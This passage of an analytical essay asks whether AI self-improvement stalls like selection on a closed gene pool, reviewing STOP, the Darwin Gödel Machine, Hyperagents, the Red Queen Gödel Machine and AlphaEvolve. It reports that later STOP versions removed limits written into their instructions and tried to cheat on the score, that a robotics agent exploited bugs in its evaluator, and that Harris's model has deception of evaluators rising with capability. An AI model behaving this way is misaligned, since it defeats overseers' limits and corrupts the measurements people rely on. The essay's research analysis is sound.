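Lenski's bacteria show a similar pattern. Chou and colleagues cite a study of five mutations from one of his populations. Four of them helped less in fitter strains, and the fifth helped more. Diminishing returns are therefore common among helpful mutations, but not universal.

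A mutation that helps at first often stops helping altogether as the population evolves. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) inserted a piece of DNA at many thousands of places in the genomes of the ancestor of Lenski's populations and its descendants. Each insertion usually disabled the gene it landed in. In one population, the proportion of beneficial insertions fell from 6.8% in the ancestor to 4.3% after 2,000 generations and 3.2% after 15,000. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped after 2,000 generations, and 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. One likely reason is that several of them altered the same process in the cell, so the first to spread made the rest redundant.

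New ways to improve also appeared. About 90% of the insertions that helped after 2,000 generations would have been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Each mutation that spread therefore changed which others would be useful, whereas the gene-pool argument suggests a fixed list of improvements. But insertions mostly show what happens when a gene stops working, so we can learn less from this experiment about mutations that refine a gene or give it a new function.

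### A new source of food

The most striking change in Lenski's experiment was one of these new functions, the ability to grow on citrate. The researchers add citrate to the liquid in the flasks because it binds metals, and the ancestor could not grow on it. One population evolved this ability, but none of the other 11 had by 2015. The citrate had been in the flasks all along, so the room for improvement came from a change in the bacteria rather than in their surroundings.

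Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their comparison because the standard fitness test does not work for bacteria that can use citrate. The power law therefore describes populations that kept competing for glucose. No curve fitted to their earlier gains could have predicted when one of them would start using a second food. Only one of the 12 populations did so, and it would be unwise to rely on such a breakthrough.

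### When progress stops and when it only slows

Most of these results fit one of three patterns, which tend to occur under different conditions.

| Pattern | Typical conditions | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops because useful variation is gone | Small, closed populations under strong selection, especially if few genes affect the trait | Crossing with another line restarts progress |
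| Progress stops because natural selection opposes the breeder | Traits that reduce fertility or survival when they become extreme | The trait moves back when the breeder stops selecting |
| Progress slows without a visible ceiling | Very large populations of microbes in a constant environment, with a steady supply of mutations | Later gains exceed the forecasts of a curve with a ceiling |

The simplest explanation for a plateau is that the population has run out of genetic variation, but a plateau alone is poor evidence of this. Reversing the selection is a better test, because a population without variation cannot respond in either direction. Even a population that does not respond to reversed selection may have lost only the variants its founders happened to carry, as the nest-building mice apparently had, and another line may still have them.

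The maize lines selected for high protein or oil do not fit the table, because after a century their response to selection had neither stopped nor slowed much. Their trait had a lot of room to increase, many genes affected it, and high protein or oil evidently did not prevent the plants from reproducing. The wheel-running mice do not fit either. They stopped responding to selection within 25 generations, although they apparently still had genetic variation and had lost no fertility. After three decades of research on them, the reason is still unknown.

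## The gene-pool argument applied to self-improving AI

No published text appears to state the whole gene-pool argument, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Selection can only keep variants that exist.
2. Selection removes variation.
3. A self-improving AI system selects among variants drawn from its own stock of knowledge, code and data.
4. Nothing refills that stock as fast as selection uses it up.
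5. The system's improvement must therefore stall.

The first two premises come from genetics, and several authors have argued for parts of the rest. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) come closest to the whole argument in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, which argues that an AI agent revising its own work gets diminishing returns as long as the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay, argues that data fundamentally limits intelligence in both brains and machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also allows that self-improvement may fizzle out, but mainly for a different reason, which is that evaluation methods may not improve quickly enough.

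If the premises are true and the stock is finite, the conclusion follows, but we can't infer from it how far the system will get first. The imaginary flock with 100 genes could move 14 standard deviations before it stopped.

### What plays the part of the gene pool

A herd's gene pool consists of the variants its animals carry. In an AI system, at least three things could correspond to it.

| Possible gene pool | Does selection use it up? | Can the system add to it? |
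|---|---|---|
| Saved versions of the program | Only if the system deletes the rejected ones | Yes, by writing new versions |
| Data and stored knowledge | No, though rereading teaches less each time | Yes, by gathering evidence or drawing new conclusions |
| Changes the system can find and test | Yes, as it makes the good ones | Only if some changes make others possible |

The premise that selection removes variation applies poorly to software whose old versions are saved. A herd loses a variant for good when the last animal carrying it dies, but a computer can easily store every rejected program. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that coding agents usually overwrite each draft with the next, but that this is a design choice.

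The changes a system can find and test are a better match, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues base their argument on them. Suppose a system's quality score starts at 0.4 and cannot exceed 1. Its gains can total at most 0.6, so at most 6 rounds can add 0.1 or more, and at most 60 can add 0.01 or more. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero. A score that rises by at least some fixed amount every round has no ceiling.

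This proof depends on there being a maximum score. That is different from assuming a fixed set of changes, because a fixed set could contain infinitely many changes whose combined value has no maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also say that a system whose gains keep shrinking will level off even if its set of changes grows. Without a maximum score this does not follow, because gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink but add up without limit.

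A system may also be able to enlarge the set by itself. An AI agent consists of a trained model and the software around it, such as tools, tests and instructions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. The agent can then check changes it could not check before, although the model is the same. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect a fixed model to eventually cap the agent's improvement, but they have not yet run the experiment they propose to test their hypothesis.

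Their data show that gains level off, but not why. When an agent worked on 55 real software issues, each extra round of revision helped less. In 401 real development sessions, successive saved changes altered steadily less code. But the same decline appeared in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so it could simply reflect that less is left to change as a job nears completion.

Using more agents does not necessarily add variation. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one family of models on 55 issues. They found at least one issue that none of the agents solved, and 23 that a majority failed. Picking the best answer from such a group cannot improve on the best answer any member gave. A thousand near-copies of one model may therefore have little variation, like a large but inbred herd.

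### Designed changes and random mutations

Selection can only keep variants that already exist, but a designer can create new ones on purpose. Suppose an improvement needs three particular changes at once, each of which is harmful without the others. If each arises by mutation in one birth in 100 million, all three arise together in about one in 10²⁴. A programmer who understands why all three are needed might make them in an afternoon.

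Random mutation would also find the combination given enough births, so in principle design is only faster. But no herd is large enough in practice, so design can reach some improvements that breeding never would. The designer is then limited by the ideas it can find.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks this limit is severe. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that optimisation can produce unexpected abilities within a prescribed space of possibilities, but doubts that it can produce new conceptual frameworks. He asks what gradient, or path of small improvements, leads from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

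The prescribed space barely restricts a system that writes programs, though. Harris (2026) calculates in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that the number of programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs are useless, but they include any theory that someone could write as a program of that size. Since the space already contains the new framework, Klainerman's question is how a system would find it.

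### Harris's model

Harris replaces random mutation with directed design. In his model, every possible program is a point on an infinite tree, with branches leading to the successors that program might design, so a lineage never returns to an earlier design. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each successor. A program's fitness is the amount of computing that people give to its descendants. In each generation, the model multiplies the quantity of each program by its fitness and divides the result among its successors.

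In this model, fitness does not have to rise. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever. Directed design, like mutation, supplies new variants but does not guarantee that they will be good.

Over many generations, selection favours programs with successful descendants, even if the programs themselves perform poorly. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If they start in equal numbers, A's line makes up three quarters of the population after one generation. After ten generations, B's line makes up 99.4%. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 2 for B.

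Harris then adds two assumptions under which average fitness does approach the highest fitness of any reachable program. The first is that fitness has an upper bound. The second, which he calls η-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which from then on only copies itself. A bad successor can then never wipe out a good design. Over 100 generations, a locked line with a fitness of 2 also grows about 169 times as much as one with a fitness of 1.9.

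Under these assumptions, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so nearly every program has stopped redesigning itself. The gene-pool argument predicts a similar stall, but from a different cause. Even an endless supply of variants does not guarantee endless improvement. In one of Harris's examples, the best line of descent produces a new design in every generation, but its fitnesses are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2.

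If fitness has no upper bound, locking ensures that the average reaches arbitrarily high values, although a large share of the population may still be failures at any given time. The model therefore does not show whether self-improvement has a ceiling, because the answer depends on whether one assumes that fitness is bounded.

A bound on fitness also need not limit capability. If people allocate computing according to a test, a program with a perfect score has maximum fitness even if it could become far more capable. Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness independently of capability, then under the same assumptions both deception and capability rise to their highest reachable levels.

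Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems. Like asexual organisms, its programs cannot merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems, whereas real programmers constantly borrow code. The model may therefore underestimate how quickly a community of AI systems could combine its discoveries. It also takes the probability of designing each successor as given, so it cannot show whether AI systems would be good enough designers to keep refilling their stock.

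### Self-training without an outside signal

One simple way to produce a successor model is to train it on text the current model wrote. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows that this process has no built-in tendency to produce a better model.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Call the present model's distribution Q and its successor's R. If the successor is trained in the standard way on text from Q, its average error on that text is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). H(Q), the entropy of Q, does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when they are identical. The successor that minimises this error is therefore an exact copy of the present model. If the present model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, so does that successor,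 however much text it trains on.

With a limited amount of text, the copy is imperfect. In a simplified version, the successor adopts the frequencies in a sample of N outputs. Diversity, the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls by an average of 1/N of its current value each generation. This is the formula for genetic drift, with N in place of 2Ne. If N is 100, about half the diversity is gone after 69 generations. Unlike a sealed herd under selection, which improves before it stalls, this loop has nothing that favours better outputs.

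Zenil and colleagues also calculate how much outside information would correct such a loop. Suppose each successor mixes the present model's distribution with a fixed reference distribution, such as that of accurate text. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds, and the error keeps falling towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The loop can therefore use less and less outside information each round and still correct the error, provided that the sum of the shares grows without limit. However, it can only approach the reference distribution and cannot improve on it.

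The researchers used 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of ones and zeros, to test what difference outside evidence makes. They started three loops with the same eight digits and ran each for 14 rounds.

| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later digits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own predictions | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digits at random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% |
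| True digits where the loop was least certain | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%. All three loops were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so this consistency did not indicate progress.

Zenil and colleagues go further and argue that sustained self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal diagrams, and testing their consequences. The equations about self-training do not imply this. The experiment supports the need for outside evidence more strongly than the need for explicit models, because the loop that relied on its own predictions also used explicit rules and still failed. A language model could also meet this requirement by building and testing such models.

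The result about self-training is not a general proof that AI cannot improve itself. It does not cover:

- self-play, as in AlphaZero, where the rules of the game decide who wins
- programs that a computer scores by running them, or proofs that a proof checker verifies
- AI systems that carry out their own experiments, even if no person is involved

In all these cases, a system can generate its own candidates while something independent judges which are better. The survey by Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement had been stronger where that check was more reliable. Formal proof checkers were the most reliable, and models' opinions of their own work the least. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refining their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds, and attributes this mainly to unreliable feedback. This problem differs from an exhausted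 gene pool because it is like having a varied herd but no reliable way to tell which animals are better.

Both problems can occur together. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which an AI agent tried to discover new skills for robots. The agent stalled when its inputs stopped changing, as the gene-pool argument would predict. It also exploited errors in the software that judged its work. People made 113 repairs to the software around the agent, about twice as many as the agent's own accepted changes to the skill library.

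### A sealed herd, a locked room and a laboratory

The premise that nothing refills the stock combines two shortages. A system may lack information about the world, or it may lack the computation to work out what its information implies. Three thought experiments help separate them.

A breeder with a sealed herd and no mutation could use better records and a perfect computer model of every gene to choose parents and reach the best combination sooner, but these tools would not give her a gene variant that no animal in the herd carries. Even if the computer worked out which new gene would help, she could not make it. An AI system that works out a better program already has that program, because a program consists of information. This is the largest difference between breeding and software design, and it means that computation can add new variants to an AI system's stock but not to a herd's.

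A mathematician locked in a room with a set of axioms and unlimited time would never run out of theorems to prove, even if she learned nothing new about the world. Klainerman explains that a systematic search through all possible proofs in a fixed formal system eventually finds a proof of any statement that has one. If there is no proof, the search may run forever.

Such a search is usually far too slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols, and a computer that checked a billion billion per second would need about 300 million years. The mathematician is therefore limited by computation, and better methods greatly expand what she can prove. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Klainerman says the effort reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents. The problem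 needed a proof, which required no new measurements of fluids.

Klainerman's doubt about new concepts applies here too. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher, with Évariste Galois, who used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations are solvable. Galois's ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. But Galois did not need new evidence about the physical world, so the locked mathematician could have had the same ideas. She would struggle to recognise which of endlessly many possible definitions were worth pursuing, and she could not use a proof checker to find out.

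However long she works, she will never learn the mass of an electron unless her axioms contain it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. A result calculated from evidence and background knowledge cannot contain more information about the world than those inputs did.

Zenil and colleagues measured what computation can add when the evidence stays fixed. They revealed the first 16 digits of each hidden string, then let a program search through longer and longer rules that fitted them. With the largest search, the average prediction of all the matching rules was right about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same digits. But more than one rule fitted the 16 digits, and more computation could not identify the true one without another digit.

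Much of improving AI software is like mathematics. A system can find out whether one algorithm takes fewer steps than another by proof or by running both, because the answer depends on how the algorithms work. An AI system cut off from new outside information could therefore keep making such improvements until it ran short of computing power or better algorithms to find. Meanwhile, its knowledge of medicine or of people's plans would go out of date.

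Finally, a laboratory that can run new experiments never has to run out of information, but experiments take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence can help researchers choose what to test but cannot shorten a test. In his model, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random.

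Suppose that 1% of the available ideas work and each test takes a month. A researcher with β = 0.1 needs about nine months per discovery, one with β = 0.9 needs just over a month, and a perfect chooser needs exactly one month. No increase in intelligence can speed up the first researcher more than tenfold, even if working ideas become much rarer. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit, and in 902 when a test took 100. That difference mostly follows from the assumed test length.

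The tenfold limit also depends on testing ideas one at a time. Suppose exactly one of a million explanations is true. Checking them individually takes about half a million tests on average. A researcher who can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only 20. Researchers can also run tests in parallel, or replace some with simulations when they understand the physics well enough. Luuk is right that some delays remain, but intelligence can reduce their number by far more than his model allows.

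### The reply from human evolution

Yudkowsky's reply to the worry about exponentially rising costs was that roughly constant natural selection produced human intelligence without them.

A rough calculation gives this argument some support. Suppose ten equal steps separate modern humans from the ancestor we shared with chimpanzees about six million years ago. If each step had taken twice as long as the one before, the first would have taken about 6,000 years and the last about three million. Brains would then have grown fastest at the start, but fossil skulls show that most of the growth came in the last two million years. Brain size is only a crude measure of intelligence, but this pattern does not fit the idea that each step was much harder than the last.

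The reply also counts against any claim that selection alone must soon exhaust the variation it acts on. But unlike a closed herd, our ancestors gained new variants in every generation through mutation and recombination, and their environment kept testing the results. Human evolution therefore shows what selection can do when something keeps supplying new variation, but not that an AI system could supply its own.

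The assumption of constant pressure is doubtful too. If cleverer ancestors had to compete with cleverer rivals, or if tools and language made intelligence more useful, selection for intelligence would have become stronger over time. This could have hidden a rise in the difficulty of each step. We also have only one example, and it is a biased one, because a lineage in which further steps were too difficult would not have produced a species intelligent enough to ask the question.

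Some of the apparent progress may not have come from better brains. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that in most species genes are the only way to pass information between generations, so what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture changed this by letting people build on what earlier generations had learned. If culture accounts for much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, then a modest change in the brain had a very large effect, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to how easily selection can improve brains. Human progress would still be an encouraging example of self-improvement, but by a community that learns from the world and keeps its results.

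Even smooth progress up to human intelligence would not show that further progress takes the same effort. Hall similarly argues that even if people can build an AI system equal to a human, and that system can build another of the same level, it does not follow that either people or the AI system can improve themselves without limit.

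## AI agents that rewrite their own code

If the gene-pool argument is right, a self-improving system that keeps more versions of itself should improve for longer. Researchers can now test this on AI agents. The software around an agent's language model is ordinary code, so an agent that can write code can also rewrite that software. EURISKO's edits to its own control code always produced bugs, but recent language models often write changes that work.

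### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) began with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the improver prompted a language model for better versions and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code. They scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to a practice task, finding a hidden pattern in noisy strings of ones and zeros. The improver could become any program, but the language model, the task and the scoring rule stayed fixed.

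With GPT-4 as the model, the average score over five runs rose in each of three rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell. The loop was the same in both cases, so the model determined whether scores rose or fell. An improver from a fourth round with GPT-4 also did better than the original on five unfamiliar tasks. On a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, its solutions scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original improver's.

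*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a suggestion by the mathematician John von Neumann that could explain this pattern. He thought machines below some critical complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. The STOP results are consistent with such a threshold, but two models are too few to establish one.

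### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP passed a single improver from round to round, while *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept an archive of versions. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tries each change and measures the result.

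The first agent was a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system chose a parent agent from the archive. A second model read a log of the parent's failures and suggested a new feature, which the parent wrote into a copy of its own code. The system then ran the copy on a coding test and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Agents could rewrite their tools, instructions and working methods, but not the models, the test or the rules for choosing parents.

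Those rules gave each agent a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of test tasks it solved and n is the number of its offspring that could still edit code. With no such offspring, an agent that solved half the tasks was about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solved a fifth. Once the better agent had nine, and the other still had none, the two were almost equally likely.

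Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Newer models score far higher without self-modification, so the comparisons within the experiment matter more than the scores. The researchers removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The Polyglot column gives results on 50 exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
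|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row lacked selection as well as stored variety, so its poor result may not be due to the missing variety alone. Each new agent replaced the previous one as long as it could still edit code, so a harmful change became the starting point for the next round. The version that always chose the best agent is a better test because it kept selection and stopped only the weaker agents from reproducing. It gained about 20 points on SWE-bench instead of 30, so access to the weaker agents accounted for about a third of the progress.

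Weaker agents helped because some of them had better descendants. The line that led to the final SWE-bench agent included two changes, in rounds 4 and 56, that lowered the score. A search that always branched from the best agent would have abandoned that line.

Self-modification contributed about as much as the weaker agents did. When the starting agent wrote all the changes, the system still gained 19 points, although its progress soon tapered off, so nearly two thirds of the improvement did not require agents to become better at improving agents. The comparison also favours the full system because its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-modification. These differences are probably not just luck, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

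Some of the changes worked better with other models than others did. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent, developed using a different model, scored 36.8% on the full benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent. Many of the changes to this agent had apparently made up for weaknesses that the newer model did not have.

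### Hyperagents

An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting itself, because both are programming tasks. Getting better at other work, such as reviewing scientific papers, doesn't necessarily make an agent a better programmer. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which version to modify next stayed fixed in the main experiments.

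The researchers ran each version of the system five times, for 100 rounds. In one task, the agents predicted whether conferences had accepted papers. In the other, they wrote scoring rules for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on new test tasks.

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
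| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.12 |

The agent's judgement improved less than the rise from 0 to 0.71 suggests. The starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and guessing in the right format would have scored about 0.5. But the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive usually failed to fix even the format.

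Some of the meta agents gave themselves a memory. In one entry, an agent noted that the reviewer from generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, while the one from generation 64 was more balanced. It planned to combine their strengths. The programs in Harris's model cannot combine designs this way.

To test whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general, the researchers moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading answers to mathematical olympiad problems. They measured improvement@50, the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best one a meta agent produces in 50 attempts. The meta agent could not change itself during these attempts.

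| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that the system had improved its ability to improve. Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced no such benefit. Here too, the starting score was 0 because of the answer format, so part of the gain came from fixing a simple fault quickly.

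The evidence that such gains accumulate is much weaker. When the researchers ran the system for 200 rounds on the grading task, with the meta agent free to change, it reached 0.64 with agents from earlier runs and 0.61 without them. The difference was not statistically significant, although with five runs of each, it would have had to be very consistent to reach significance. Experience from earlier runs clearly saved time but may not have raised the level the system eventually reached. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

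### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The agents in all these experiments faced fixed tests, as did nearly all the systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator improves along with the agents. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

They built on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the DGM. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses each parent agent by the combined success rate of that agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its descendants solve 300 of 1,000, while agent B solves 40 of 100 and its descendants solve 450 of 1,000. The combined rates are 32% and 45%, so the search favours B even though A itself solves more tasks.

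To stop the evaluator from simply becoming more generous, Iacob and colleagues divided each run into periods and kept the evaluator fixed within each one. Meanwhile, the system bred possible replacements and tested them on examples with known answers. A replacement took over at the end of a period only if it did better than the current evaluator on those examples. The system then deleted every score that depended on the old evaluator, because judgements by different evaluators are not comparable.

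On DeepSWE, a newer set of long programming tasks, the evolving evaluator was a code reviewer used alongside the benchmark's own tests. The search used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and the resulting programs were also tested at higher effort. The table gives the share of new tasks the programs solved.

| Reasoning effort | Basic program | After search with a fixed evaluator | After search with an evolving evaluator |
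|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents partway through, while the search with an evolving evaluator kept improving. The difference at low effort is modest, though, and chance could explain part of it, since the percentages match 92 and 84 successes in 112 attempts.

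The advantage over the basic program also shrinks from 13 points at low effort to 9 at medium and under 3 at high. A better program and longer reasoning seem to fix some of the same mistakes, much as several helpful mutations in Chou's bacteria reduced the same problem.

The results for writing scientific papers were more striking. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from a system with a fixed evaluator and 38.8% from one with an evolving evaluator, which used about the same amount of computing. Five times as much computing then raised acceptance only to 40.5%. Gains in writing mathematical proofs were small and mixed. The best evolved agent had a higher average score than a system designed by people, but produced fewer perfect proofs. Without the evolved grader on the panel, its average score was no longer higher.

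In a blog post about the project, Iacob and colleagues point out that the examples with known answers stop the evaluator from drifting but also limit the system by tying the evaluator to what those examples can measure. The team had not yet tested at scale whether longer runs would keep bringing gains.

### Improving the code that trains models

None of these agents could change the language model inside them. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, affected its own models indirectly. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, some starting code and a program that scores solutions. Language models then propose changes, and the system stores the best working versions in a database as starting points for later proposals. To preserve variety, the database can keep separate populations or the best program of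 each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%. AlphaEvolve did contribute to its own development, but a single saving is like the single bond in Yudkowsky's example, which raises income only once.

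The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar experiment on a much smaller scale. According to Fortune (2026), his "autoresearch" agent spent two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, or one in 35. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the changes also worked together on a model with twice as many layers, cutting training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average of about 0.6% per change. The agent found improvements that Karpathy had missed, but the experiment was not recursive, because the faster training did not improve the agent.

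### Why the gains level off

Each system had a protected level, as the next table shows.

| System | Could it change its own program? | Could it change its test? | Could it change its model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | yes | no | no |
| DGM | yes, except the search rules | no | no |
| Hyperagents | yes, except the search rules | no | no |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | yes, except the search rules | partly | no |
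| AlphaEvolve | no | no | only the cost of training it |
| Autoresearch | no | no | no |

The fixed model is one likely cause of a plateau. A better program can help a model use its abilities, for instance by making several attempts and picking the best, but it cannot help much with problems that the model never solves. If the model is limiting an agent, a stronger model should raise the agent's score immediately, as happened when the best DGM agent on SWE-bench switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

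A fixed test can also stop progress before any agent reaches a perfect score. As agents improve, the differences between them get smaller and harder to detect. If two agents each attempt 200 separate tasks and solve about half, one must lead by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A one-point lead would be significant only with about 19,000 tasks each. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers, but a search can still easily reach a point where real improvements go undetected. Iacob and colleagues saw this in their experiments with a fixed evaluator, where all the candidates eventually looked about equally good.

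Agents can also exploit the test. When Zelikman and colleagues wrote limits on running time and model use into STOP's instructions, later versions removed the limits and tried to cheat on the score. In the Red Queen experiments, a reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of papers by people. Writers judged by such a reviewer could raise their scores without writing better papers. Iacob and colleagues largely corrected this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

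Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, thinks the main obstacle is checking the AI's work. He told Der Spiegel that people still have to do this and to choose which code the AI should improve (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Jeff Clune, a co-author of both the DGM and *Hyperagents*, told the magazine that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. He put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has co-founded a company that is trying to build self-improving AI.

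Finally, a search may have too few useful variants, as the gene-pool argument predicts. The DGM tests support this, since the system made less progress when it could not return to weaker agents. But stored variety does not guarantee continued improvement. The fixed-evaluator search on DeepSWE also kept an archive, yet it stalled while the search with an evolving evaluator did not. At least part of its problem was failing to find or recognise the right changes, rather than discarding useful variants.

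### Measuring whether improvement gets easier

A rising score doesn't show whether a system is getting better at improving itself. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a more direct measure called recursive gain. A round of self-improvement has positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

- The old system helped to make the new one, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed the process.
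- The new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work.

Suppose an agent needs 100 attempts to reduce its error rate by a tenth. If its successor needs 80 attempts to reduce its own error rate by another tenth, the recursive gain is positive. If the successor needs 125, it is still the better agent, but improvement has become harder. Because luck affects how many attempts an agent needs, Sunehag would compare the work required to succeed with the same reliability, such as nine times out of ten.

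In this framework, recursive self-improvement means that positive gains continue over several generations. These gains cannot continue forever if the size of the improvement stays the same. An agent that initially needs 100 attempts can reduce that number at most 99 times, because it always needs at least one. After that, it can show further recursive gain only by making larger improvements or by needing less outside information.

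Whether a system shows recursive gain can depend on whether improvements are compared in points or in percentages. With a fixed supply of computing power, a system whose growth exponent p is between 0 and 1 needs less and less work for each further point of capability, but more and more for each further 1%. It would therefore show recursive gain when measured in points but not in percentages.

Improvement@50 is close to this measure because it fixes the number of attempts and compares the gains. The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* suggests that later meta agents were better improvers than the first one. But it compared meta agents from only two stages, and it tested how well they improved poor task agents rather than whether they could make comparable improvements to themselves. Measuring each generation in a long run would show whether agents' ability to make improvements kept rising,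 levelled off or fell.

Sunehag also explains how AI progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more total work. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of human work and a million hours of computer time, and the next takes 200 human hours and three million computer hours. If people and computers can work in parallel, a laboratory with 100 human hours and a million computer hours available each day needs at least ten days for the first improvement but only three for the second. The second uses three times as much computing but arrives sooner because the laboratory was short of human time, and the second improvement needs less of it.

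## Models trained on their own output

Agents that rewrite their own code usually don't change the language model inside them, because that takes training. When each new model is trained only on the previous model's output, diversity falls according to the formula for genetic drift. The simplest example is a series of bell curves, each fitted to samples from the one before.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

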